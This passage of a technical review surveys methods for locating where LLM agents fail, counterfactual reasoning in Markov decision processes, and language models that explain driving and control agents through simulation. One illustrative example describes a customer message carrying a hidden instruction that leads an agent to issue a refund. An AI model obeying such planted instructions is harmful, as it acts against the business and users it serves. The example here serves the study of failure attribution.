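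The researchers then asked language models to find the error in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by going through it step by step, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Scores were much higher by 2026. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have a model draw a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follow the links back from the failure. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, address the problem that later steps often look worse than the original error. In one log, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover. Their method, SOAP, uses a language model's activations to score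 how far each step departs from ordinary steps. It then passes part of each score back to the earlier steps that received most of the model's attention.

| Method | Correct step, automatically generated systems | Correct step, hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 reading the whole log | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Adaptive influence graphs with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

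Much of the improvement since 2025 comes from stronger models (first row). The SOAP figures cover only half of the logs, so the result for hand-built systems is about 10 correct answers out of 29. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on labelled runs and beat the best baseline by 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points on the two parts of the benchmark.

None of these methods reruns the agent, so a high score means agreement with the annotators. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a completed log is not enough to distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it.

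### Rerunning the agent from the suspected step

Some methods repair a step and let the task continue. DoVer edits a plan or message and, according to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), accepts the repair if it succeeds in two of three replays. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest edit to a step that turns the failure into a success. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that CausalFlow runs the later steps only where it can and otherwise predicts their result.

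A successful repair does not prove that the repaired step caused the failure. Telling an agent the answer at step 9 could rescue a run that went wrong at step 2. Benchmark builders can avoid this uncertainty by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and then inserted an error, producing 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. *AgenTracer* uses replay and inserted faults to produce training data for a small model that finds errors. But inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own.

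*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead has the same agent make the decision again many times. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and issues the refund, but would choose the refund only 60% of the time if it decided again. Rerunning from either the lookup or the decision then leads to a refund in 60% of runs, while rerunning from the command that issues the refund always leads to one. The lookup appears as important as the decision only because rerunning from it also repeats the decision. Shah therefore identifies the cause as the latest step at which rerunning can still change the outcome, which here is the decision.

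All these tests depend on restoring the agent's situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one with a scripted policy. Runs continued from the same saved state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved states left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final outcome was the same throughout, so checking only for success would have missed the problem.

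### How judges' answers compare with reruns

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured where coding agents lost their chance of success. They replayed the recorded commands of failed runs, checked the results against the recording, and dropped the runs that did not match (about a quarter). From selected steps, they let the agent continue many times and ran the task's own tests on the results. The proportion of successes estimates

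V(hₜ) = P(success | history up to step t),

and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop in V. On one task the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations before step 6 and in none of 32 after it. The step was a file search that turned the agent's attention to the wrong part of the program.

Four OpenAI models also read the logs of 47 failed runs and named the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers identified the decisive step. For 66% of the steps they named, the measured chance of success did not fall. The two newest models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

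These figures somewhat overstate the judges' failure. A first mistake can be a real mistake without reducing the chance of success, and some comparisons used only 16 continuations on each side, too few to detect a small drop reliably. Even the full procedure, which used an average of 331 continuations per run, identified the exact decisive step in only 28% of simulated repetitions.

Restarting the agent at the point each method identifies gives a better comparison. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the point their measurements indicated would raise the agent's success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the point a judge labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because this would also interrupt runs that were going to succeed. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated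 26% if it had continued.

### Failures without a single decisive step

In 30 of the 47 failed runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Other failures have no harmful step at all. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 596 failures by customer-service agents for the first action that made the goal unreachable. Replay confirmed such an action in only 66. In the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and by convention the label marks the step where it gave up. A rule that always selects the last step therefore matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time without using any of the run's content. Its accuracy fell to near chance on the failures that replay could confirm.

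Single-step tests miss redundant errors because correcting one leaves another that is enough to cause failure. Likewise, a robot facing both a red light and a pedestrian would still stop if either were removed. Suppose a booking agent enters the wrong date at step 3 and the wrong name at step 7, and either error ruins the booking. If only one step is corrected and the rest are left as recorded, the booking still fails, so the test finds neither error. If the agent instead continues afresh after each correction, fixing the date lets the booking succeed whenever the agent then gets the name right, but fixing the name never helps because the date is already wrong. The test then identifies only the date error as a cause, although the wrong name would have ruined the booking by itself.

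Finding both errors requires changing several steps together. Shah does this with Shapley values, which average each step's effect over combinations where some steps stay as recorded and the agent decides the others again. In an artificial task that failed only if two steps both went wrong, testing one step at a time overstated their combined effect. The Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third. Their sum, 0.909, was close to the exact total of 0.91. Shah has checked the method only on artificial tasks, and a long run has so many combinations that only a sample can be tested.

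## Asking what would have happened under other actions

Rerunning an agent from some point in an episode does not show what would have happened in that particular episode under a different action, because chance events differ between reruns. Suppose a delivery robot takes the left-hand street and arrives on time. A thousand simulated trips down the right-hand street would give only the general success rate for that route. To find out whether the robot would also have been on time by the right-hand street that day, a researcher has to keep that day's traffic and change only the action.

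When a patient dies, people may ask whether another treatment would have saved them. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that a malpractice case depends on the answer, because the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's error. Similarly, the methods in this section mostly change an agent's actions to find out how the episode would have ended, whereas methods that use counterfactual states change what the agent sees to find out how it would act.

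### One success, three possible answers

Suppose each street gets the robot to its destination on time on half of all days. Yesterday it took the left-hand street and succeeded. Its chance of success on the right-hand street that day depends on what makes it late:

| Cause of lateness | Right-hand street in general | Right-hand street yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, which slows both streets on half of all days | 0.5 | 1 |
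| Accidents, which happen on each street independently | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A van, which blocks one street or the other each day | 0.5 | 0 |

If rain is the cause, yesterday must have been dry, so the other street was clear too. If the van is the cause, it was not on the left-hand street, so it must have been on the right.

All three stories give the same MDP, because each action has the same probability of success in all of them. They differ only in their SCMs, that is, in how one day's luck affects both actions. Trials that record only the street and the arrival time cannot distinguish the stories, since the robot can take only one street each day. Statisticians therefore call the counterfactual about the other street non-identifiable from these trials.

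The problem affects individual episodes but not averages. Oberst and Sontag show that counterfactual returns, averaged over the recorded episodes, match the ordinary expected return of the new policy. In the van story, for example, the right-hand street works only on the days when the left-hand street doesn't, which is still half of all days.

### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single answer, a researcher has to assume something about the noise. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred. Let pᵢ be its probability under the action taken and p′ᵢ its probability under the alternative. Another outcome j can replace i in the counterfactual only if

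p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ.

In other words, the alternative action must favour j more than it favours i, relative to the action taken. For the robot, both ratios are 1, so taking the other street does not make lateness more likely relative to success. Under this condition, the robot would therefore certainly have been on time by the other street. This matches the rain story, but it is completely wrong if the real cause is the van.

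If the right-hand street worked on only 30% of days, stability would give a counterfactual success rate of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With two outcomes, the condition always settles the answer. With more, it can leave several answers open, so Oberst and Sontag specify a full model, the Gumbel-max SCM:

1. For each possible next state, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute g = −log(−log u). These values follow the Gumbel distribution.
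2. Add each g to the logarithm of that state's probability, and move to the state with the highest total. This reproduces the MDP's probabilities exactly.
3. To analyse a recorded step, find noise that fits it, for example by drawing many sets of values and discarding those that lead to a different state.
4. Keep that noise, substitute the probabilities under the alternative action, and again take the highest total.

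Many sets of noise fit the same record, so repeating the last two steps gives a probability for each counterfactual outcome.

An example from Oberst and Sontag shows what the stability condition prevents. An action has four possible outcomes, and outcome 2 occurs. A common way to simulate such an action is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome and pick a random point. The order of the segments makes no difference to the probabilities, but it changes the counterfactual:

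| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual, segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, segments in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual, Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |

With the first ordering, the result would have been outcome 3, even though the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Stability rules this out, but stability is an assumption, and Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data could distinguish the Gumbel-max model from others that fit the same probabilities.

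### Using counterfactuals to find a dangerous policy

Oberst and Sontag applied the model to simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracks four vital signs and offers three treatments. A well-informed policy, standing in for the physicians, treated 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each. The researchers then removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated an MDP from the remaining data, and computed a new treatment policy from it.

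Two standard methods predicted a higher return for the new policy than for the physicians' policy, although the new policy was much worse. The average counterfactual return was too high by a similar amount, but examining individual cases helped locate the fault. About 10% of the patients had died under the physicians but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The estimated MDP did not include glucose, and in the records, patients whose other three vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped.

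The counterfactual recovery was therefore false, but it was specific enough for a doctor with the patient's chart to see why. The counterfactual versions matched the real case exactly until the two policies chose different treatments, while a new simulation would have been harder to compare with the chart because it could differ from the first step.

### The best alternative with few changes

People may struggle to learn from a completely different policy. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) look for the best alternative that changes at most k of the recorded actions.

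Their method uses the Gumbel-max model to compute a counterfactual transition probability P̃ for each step of the episode. It then works backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still allowed. If a is the recorded action at that point, then

h(s, r, c) = max { R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c), max over a′ ≠ a of [ R(s, a′) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a′) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1) ] },

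where R is the reward and the sums run over the possible next states s′. The first option keeps the recorded action. The other uses up one change. When c reaches 0, only the recorded actions remain.

This technique, dynamic programming, avoids listing every alternative sequence of actions. Its running time grows in proportion to n²mTk, for n states, m actions, T steps and at most k changes to the recorded actions. With 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and up to 3 changes, that product is 16,500, while there are more than a million sequences to list. The result is a policy rather than a fixed sequence, because the record does not fully determine the noise and the best later change may depend on how the patient responds to an earlier one.

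Those figures match the largest case in the researchers' study of therapy for depression. They used records of 73 patients who attended between 10 and 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The states were five levels of severity, the actions were 11 themes that a therapist could choose for a session, and the reward was higher when severity was lower. The method recommended a theme at a given severity level only if a therapist in the data had used it at that level.

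With three changes allowed, the expected improvement was modest for most patients and exceeded 3% for only a fifth. Tsirtsis and colleagues take this to mean that most therapists' choices were close to optimal. For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The recommended changes fell mostly at three sessions, the first of which came when the patient had begun to get worse after a partial recovery. The changes replaced cognitive restructuring (changing patterns of thought) with behavioural activation (resuming activities). A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because cognitive restructuring is very hard to use when symptoms are severe.

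Her opinion supports the recommendation as general advice, but it cannot confirm that this patient would have recovered better. Therapists may also have chosen themes for reasons that the severity score does not capture, which could make the estimated effects of the themes wrong. The data contain fewer than 1,400 transitions between sessions for 55 combinations of severity and theme. Tsirtsis and colleagues warn that the usefulness of the explanations depends crucially on the choice of SCM.

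### Bounds that hold for every compatible model

A researcher can compute the range of answers across all SCMs that fit the MDP, instead of choosing one. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) represents each possible value of the noise as a list that gives the next state for every combination of state and action. An SCM then assigns a probability to each list. The therapy model has 5⁵⁵ possible lists, too many to search directly.

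Lally and colleagues prove that the search reduces to short formulas. Let p be the probability of the recorded outcome under the recorded action, and q the probability of some outcome under the alternative. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p).

For the robot, p and q are both 0.5, so the range is 0 to 1 and the record does not narrow the probability that the other street would have worked. If the right-hand street worked on 90% of days, the range would be 0.8 to 1. Out of 100 days, the left-hand street works on 50 and the right-hand street fails on 10. Even if all 10 failures fell on days when the left-hand street worked, the right-hand street would still work on 40 of those 50 days, or 0.8 of them.

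Wide ranges add up over many steps, so Lally and colleagues narrow them with two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. The other, counterfactual monotonicity, has two parts:

- The outcome that occurred cannot be less likely in the counterfactual than it ordinarily would be under the alternative action.
- An outcome that could have occurred but did not cannot be more likely than it ordinarily would be.

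Monotonicity alone would narrow the robot's range to between 0.5 and 1, which excludes the van. Stability narrows it to exactly 1.

Monotonicity also corrects an oddity in the Gumbel-max model. Suppose a system in state 0 can move to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moves to state 1. Had it started in state 1 instead, it would ordinarily have gone to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. The observed move is no reason to favour either destination, yet the Gumbel-max model changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Stability alone allows each probability to be anything from 0 to 1, and adding monotonicity fixes them at 0.4 and 0.6.

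The researchers then computed a policy with the best possible worst-case performance within the bounds. They compared it with the best policy under the Gumbel-max model in five simulated settings. Two were versions of a grid world with a dangerous square, and one version was much more random than the other.

| Setting | Average width of bounds, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions | Worst-case return, robust policy | Worst-case return, Gumbel-max policy |
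|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, less random | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, more random | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy was certain to do best in this comparison because it maximises the quantity in the last two columns. The size of the gap is more informative, since it shows that a sepsis treatment plan that looks best under the Gumbel-max model could do far worse if another compatible model is the true one. The robust policy's drawback is its caution. For one sepsis patient who had a catastrophic outcome, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. In the more random grid world, the bounds cover over half of the possible range even with both assumptions, so many questions about single episodes have no precise answer.

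Computing the bounds with the formulas was also 4 to 251 times faster than estimating Gumbel-max probabilities, which requires drawing many samples of noise.

### When the probabilities come from limited data

These bounds assume that the researcher knows the MDP's transition probabilities exactly, but in practice researchers estimate them from records, as in the therapy study. A later extension, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), replaces each probability with a confidence interval. Assuming stability and monotonicity, it computes counterfactual bounds that cover every MDP within the intervals and every SCM compatible with each of those MDPs. If the intervals contain the true MDP with 90% confidence, the bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

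The researchers tested the bounds in the less random grid world by estimating the return of a good policy from episodes of a worse one. The good policy's true return was 333.

| Simulated episodes used to estimate the MDP | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| None (exact probabilities known) | 249 | 387 |

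More data narrows the gap between the bounds from 215 to 148, but a gap of 138 would remain even if the probabilities were known perfectly. Most of the uncertainty in this example therefore comes from not knowing the causal model, which more episodes of the same kind cannot identify.

The extension also looks for the smallest number of action changes that would have raised the expected return to a chosen level, even in the worst case. Like the method of Tsirtsis and colleagues, it tracks how many changes remain. In one grid-world episode, the agent walked into a fire. If one action had been changed so that the agent turned back towards the start, it would have avoided the fire in most counterfactual versions of the episode, but it would never have reached its goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal in over 60% of them. Which actions caused the failure therefore depends on whether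 success means avoiding the fire or reaching the goal.

The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed. A user who relied on it might conclude that one different action would have been enough when other compatible models require two. It was also slower, averaging 293 seconds per episode in the aircraft task, compared with 10 seconds for the bounds.

Both sets of bounds hold only if the recorded state includes everything that affects both the choice of action and the result. The sepsis records without glucose would not meet this condition, so the bounds could exclude the true value. Lally and colleagues leave such hidden causes to future work. Most of their tests used 100,000 simulated episodes, far more than a clinic is likely to have.

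### Regenerating text with the same noise

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one at random according to these probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) treats this draw as a Gumbel-max SCM. One can then change the prompt or part of an answer and regenerate the rest with the original noise.

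In one example, a model answers that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with new noise, it thanks the user for asking and returns the question. With the original noise, it adds that purple is the colour of lavender, so the new answer keeps the structure of the old one.

To do this, Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token, which adds almost no overhead. Reusing the same random seed would not work, because the model now restarts partway through the answer and the random numbers would no longer line up with the same tokens. Stability then makes the model more likely to keep its original wording. Suppose the model chose token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and the only other option had 0.4. If a change to the prompt raises A to 0.7, the model will choose A again. Common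 settings that stop a model from choosing unlikely tokens can break this guarantee.

If nobody saved the noise, researchers can infer noise values that could have produced the text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays noise to generate counterfactual versions of student writing.

Pona and colleagues call text regenerated in this way a token-level counterfactual. A language agent's regenerated reply may stay close to the original tokens but not to the original action, because the meaning of a short reply depends on the situation. For example, stability can still favour "2" even if "2" stands for one option in the original scene and an unrelated one in the changed scene.

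Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to the whole approach. If the sampling is truly random, the past draw leaves no hidden noise to hold fixed, so we can find out what the model might have written by running it on the new prompt. Fixing Gumbel noise biases the new answers towards the original. This is useful for some purposes but hinders explanation, which often looks for a small change to the prompt that produces a very different answer. The paper's 2025 version extends the objection to work on MDPs, including that of Tsirtsis and colleagues. On this view, if the streets are truly random, the robot's chance on the right-hand street is 0.5 whatever happened on the left.

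The disagreement is about what the noise represents. Rain and vans are facts about a particular day, so it makes sense to hold them fixed even if nobody recorded them. A language model's draw depends only on its random number generator. Someone who has saved the generator's state can work out exactly what that program would have written, but another program with the same probabilities and a different sampling method might have written something else. Holding the noise fixed therefore gives information about one implementation, while running the model again gives information about its probabilities.

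### What a controller would have reported

When a language model controls equipment, a different request can change both the model's commands and the way the equipment responds. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study an agent that configures a 5G base station. An operator describes what they want, the agent turns the request into settings, the network runs and returns measurements of data rate and delay, and the agent writes a report. The operator may then wonder what the report would have been if they had asked for something else. The method answers in five steps:

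1. The operator edits the request.
2. The system retrieves the noise from the agent's original text and infers the network's noise from the settings and measurements.
3. The agent chooses settings for the new request with its original noise.
4. A simulator runs those settings with the inferred network noise.
5. The agent reports on the simulated measurements, again with its original noise.

Inferring the network's noise is the hard part, because the noise includes conditions such as users' positions and signal strengths. A neural network trained on simulator runs estimates the noise from the settings and measurements.

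The evaluation compared the method with two kinds of rerun that used the new request but ignored the original episode. For each of 100 test cases, GPT-4 then picked the report closest to the true counterfactual.

| Method | Average error, data rate | Average error, delay | Picked as closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual generation | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Rerunning the real system | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
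| Rerunning the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

The method beat even a new run of the real system, because that run took place under different network conditions. But the "real" system was itself a detailed simulation, so Farzaneh and colleagues could replay it with the same random seed to obtain the true answer. The method's own simulator was a simplified version of the same program. It may resemble a physical network less closely, which could make the results worse.

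Because several values of the network's noise may fit one episode, the researchers also generate a set of possible reports. They use 150 cases with known answers to tune three thresholds, which determine how good a report must be, how much it must differ from those already in the set, and when to stop generating more. The operator chooses a tolerable failure rate. If that rate is 10%, the method guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the set will contain an acceptable report in at least 90% of similar cases. If no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method returns nothing.

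In these experiments, a report counted as acceptable if a language model judged that it had the same meaning as the true counterfactual. The guarantee also requires true counterfactuals for the tuning cases. An operator cannot obtain those from a physical network, because nobody can repeat the same conditions with a different request.

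## Language models that explain other agents

A counterfactual simulation returns positions, speeds and rewards, which few users could read as an answer to their question. Several recent systems therefore have a language model explain a separate agent, such as a driving program or a trained network. The language model chooses what to test and writes the answer. The causal evidence comes from running the agent's policy in a changed situation, usually in a simulator. A language model given only a recording of the agent will still write a fluent explanation, but it may rely on how drivers usually behave instead of how this agent behaves.

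### How AXIS questions a simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation), which explains agents that share an environment. AXIS builds on a psychological theory that people prefer causes that correlate with the outcome across many similar situations. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drinking, because a sober driver would have stayed on the road and a drunk one would have crashed even without that tree.

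AXIS needs a simulator that contains the road and a policy for every vehicle. The language model can send it four queries:

| Query | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| add | Puts in a new vehicle with a given start and goal | Add a car at the junction |
| remove | Takes a vehicle out from the beginning | remove(1) |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a given time | whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40) |
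| what | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time | what(1, 40) |

Only the first three are interventions. The model chooses from named manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or stopping, and the simulator converts these to steering and acceleration. Other software turns the results, including the rewards for factors such as travel time and smooth driving, back into text.

An explanation takes these steps:

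1. The model receives the user's question and a text version of the recorded episode.
2. It sends one query, or replies DONE if it has enough information.
3. The simulator makes the change and runs the episode forward, with the other vehicles reacting according to their policies.
4. The model reads the result and writes an interim explanation.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to 10 rounds, although most models stopped earlier.
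6. The model writes a final explanation from everything it has collected.

Each query starts a new simulation, and AXIS does not infer the original episode's luck and hold it fixed.

### Why vehicle 0 changed lanes

In one of the test scenarios, vehicle 0 is driving in the right-hand lane towards a junction. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes hard to turn right. Vehicle 0 moves to the left-hand lane, while vehicle 2 waits at the junction. The user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes. Gyevnár and colleagues illustrate AXIS with four queries about this scenario:

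| Query | Result | The model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| what(1, 40) | Vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| remove(1) | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | Vehicle 0 was responding to vehicle 1 |
| whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40) | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| what(2, 60) | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

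The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's lane change had blocked its path and slowed it down.

The whatif query forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane and so tests the consequences of the alternative. The remove query tests the policy, because vehicle 0 is free to choose again. With vehicle 1 removed, vehicle 0 no longer changes lanes, which shows that vehicle 1's presence mattered but not that its lane change did. In another run, which Gyevnár and colleagues reported in a 2025 version of the paper, DeepSeek-R1 also prevented vehicle 1 from merging, and vehicle 0 again stayed in its lane.

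The conclusion about vehicle 2 has weaker support. A vehicle that was giving way could still have had an influence, and remove(2) would have tested this directly.

When GPT-4.1 explained the same episode without the simulator, it got the cause wrong. It wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space for vehicle 0 to overtake or go faster. With AXIS, it wrote that vehicle 0 had avoided a conflict with vehicle 1 and kept up its speed.

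### Results on ten driving scenarios

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on 22 user questions across ten scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations, and no people took part. Claude rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's description of the scenario. It also used the explanation to guess the vehicle's goal and next action, each from four options. In the table, each arrow runs from the model's explanation without a simulator to its explanation with AXIS.

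| Model | Perceived correctness | Goals guessed | Next actions guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

The paper reports that perceived correctness rose by at least 7.7% for every model, although the table shows a gain of about 7% for DeepSeek-R1. It also reports a 23% relative gain in goal prediction for four models, which amounts to three to five more correct guesses out of 22 for each model. With so few questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a single model's gain could be due to chance.

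Predictions of the next action improved for two models and got worse for three. Llama's large gain mostly made up for a low starting score. Its original explanations had misled the scoring model, Claude 3.5, which predicted fewer actions correctly with them than the 53% it guessed without any explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations from o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 confused the scoring model by mentioning too many causes.

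The comparison also favours AXIS. Its scores come from the round that Claude 3.5 rated best for correctness and user preference combined, while the models without a simulator had only one attempt. The 2025 version gives scores averaged over all rounds, and by that measure DeepSeek-R1's explanations were about as correct with AXIS as without it. However, that average puts AXIS at a disadvantage, because it includes early rounds in which the model had little evidence.

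AXIS did best on the five scenarios in which every vehicle drove rationally. In two others, a vehicle behaved irrationally, for example by stopping as if to turn left and then driving straight into vehicle 0. The language models mostly failed to account for this behaviour and never used a query that forced a vehicle to act irrationally. In the last three, a vehicle was hidden from view. The information given to the models included this possibility, but they either missed the hidden vehicle's role or treated every other vehicle as hidden.

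### Asking for a different style of control

*TalkToAgent*, by Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), lets engineers ask questions about a trained controller in everyday language. In the test case, a neural network controls a simulated system of four connected water tanks, setting the voltage of two pumps to keep the lower tanks at target levels. Five copies of a language model have separate roles. A coordinator matches the question to an analysis tool, an explainer describes the results, and a coder, an evaluator and a debugger produce any new code.

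The system handles three kinds of counterfactual question:

| Kind | Example | What changes in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What if pump 1 ran at 2.5 volts? | The voltage, for a chosen period |
| Behaviour | Why not control the tanks more cautiously? | How sharply the voltages change |
| Policy | Why not use a simple on-off controller? | The whole policy, which the coder writes as a program |

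For a behaviour question, the coordinator translates a word like "cautious" into a number α. The new action is

new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action).

Suppose a pump is running at 2 volts and the original controller would set it to 4. A cautious version with α = 0.3 would set it to 2.6 volts, and an aggressive version with α = 1.5 would set it to 5.

All three kinds of question are about what would happen if the controller acted differently. In one example, a tank's level initially moved the wrong way after its target changed, and the user asked what would happen if the controller did the opposite. The simulation showed that this would reduce the problem in that tank but make it worse in another, because each pump affects several tanks. To explain why the controller chose an action, TalkToAgent instead uses approximate Shapley values, which have the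 limits described earlier, and a breakdown of the expected reward.

Kim, Chen and colleagues wrote 90 test questions, and GPT-4.1 matched 97.5% of them to the right tool when its prompt included examples. Policy questions are riskier because the coder may write a controller that the user did not ask for. The evaluator checks for this, and adding the debugger reduced failures. The researchers judged the written explanations only by looking at examples.

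### Three ways of writing the explanation

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) studied the writing step by itself in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. Their language models could not run any tests. They received a state, the agent's action, a description of the environment's physics, and feature attributions from Integrated Gradients, a method based on the network's derivatives. The agents balanced a pole in Cartpole and landed a spacecraft in Lunar Lander. The researchers compared three methods:

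- **Chain-of-thought:** the model reasons through the prompt step by step and writes one explanation.
- **Tree search:** the model criticises and rewrites its explanation several times, scores the versions, and keeps the best.
- **Fine-tuning:** the model trains on 500 explanations for each task, which a stronger model wrote and the researchers checked.

Experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness and for fidelity. Soundness requires a correct account of what the action does and how it serves the agent's goal. Fidelity requires naming the features with the highest attributions. An unsound explanation also scores 0 for fidelity.

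These are the average scores for Lunar Lander, with soundness before fidelity:

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.90 / 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 / 0.72 | 1.22 / 1.18 | 1.81 / 1.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 / 1.02 | 1.84 / 1.69 | 1.75 / 1.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 / 1.51 | 1.90 / 1.87 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.93 / 1.93 | 2.00 / 2.00 | Not tested |

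Fine-tuning helped the smaller models most, while tree search worked well for larger ones. A model already good at reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, barely needed either method. Scores were higher in Cartpole, where all three fine-tuned models reached 2.00 on both measures.

Tree search depends heavily on choosing well between versions. Soundness for Llama 70B rose from 1.22 to 1.90 when DeepSeek-R1 did the scoring, but only to 1.27 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote just the criticisms.

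High scores on these measures do not establish faithfulness. Fidelity measures agreement with the attributions, so an explanation can score 2 even if the attributions misrepresent what the agent responds to. Soundness can penalise an accurate explanation of a flawed agent. The scoring guide gives 0 to the explanation that the agent "pushes left to move away from the pad" because this contradicts the agent's goal, but a badly trained agent might do that.

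### Where the errors enter

An explanation of this kind can be wrong for three reasons.

**The simulator is wrong.** Suppose a real car always moves left before this junction because of a software fault that the simulated car lacks. After remove(1), the simulated car stays in its lane, and the language model reports that result accurately, but the real car would still move left.

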